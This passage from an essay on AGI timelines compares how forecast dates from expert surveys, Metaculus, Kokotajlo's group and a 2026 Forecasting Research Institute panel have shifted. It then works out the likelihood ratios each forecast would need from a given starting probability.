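The date that researchers forecast for AI in surveys stopped getting later at least ten years ago. It hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shrank by about a year each year. The forecast date then became much earlier, over a period that included the release of ChatGPT. But the most recent of these surveys is from December 2024, before most of the results that make AI look close today.

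The Metaculus date has since slipped about as fast as time has passed, so its forecasters have behaved much as the joke says. Their question requires some skill with physical objects, which AGI as defined here does not, so slow progress in robotics could explain part of the delay.

Kokotajlo's date moved later by much more than the time that had passed. The group then moved its dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), after its forecasters assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. When a forecast moves by years in both directions within twelve months, neither change is strong evidence of a trend.

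The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. A single survey cannot show whether these dates are receding. They are much later than the date on Metaculus, partly because the survey's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

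### How much evidence the published dates require

The formula can also give the likelihood ratio needed to reach a published forecast. An 80% chance of AGI this century and a median year of 2050 imply about a 40% chance by 2050. Starting from 1/50, the formula gives 17% by that year, so the panel's experts would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3 to reach 40%.

| Forecast | Ratio needed from 1/50 | Ratio needed from 1/300 |
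|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 40% by 2050 | 3 | 10 |
| AI Impacts survey of December 2024: 50% by 2042 | 7 | 22 |
| Metaculus, July 2026: 50% by October 2032 | 17 | 53 |

If 1/50 is a fair starting point, the signs in the earlier comparison could almost support the view of the institute's experts. The Metaculus date needs much more support. Even from Laplace's rule, which starts far too high, it requires a ratio of about 10, so its forecasters cannot be relying only on a more optimistic starting estimate. They must be giving great weight to evidence specific to AI, such as how fast test scores are rising.

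Davidson suggests that anyone who trusts surveys of experts should raise the starting figure towards the experts' estimates. That is sensible as long as the forecaster does not also multiply by the full ratio for the signs, because the experts have seen the same test scores, products and investment and have already taken them into account in the dates they gave.
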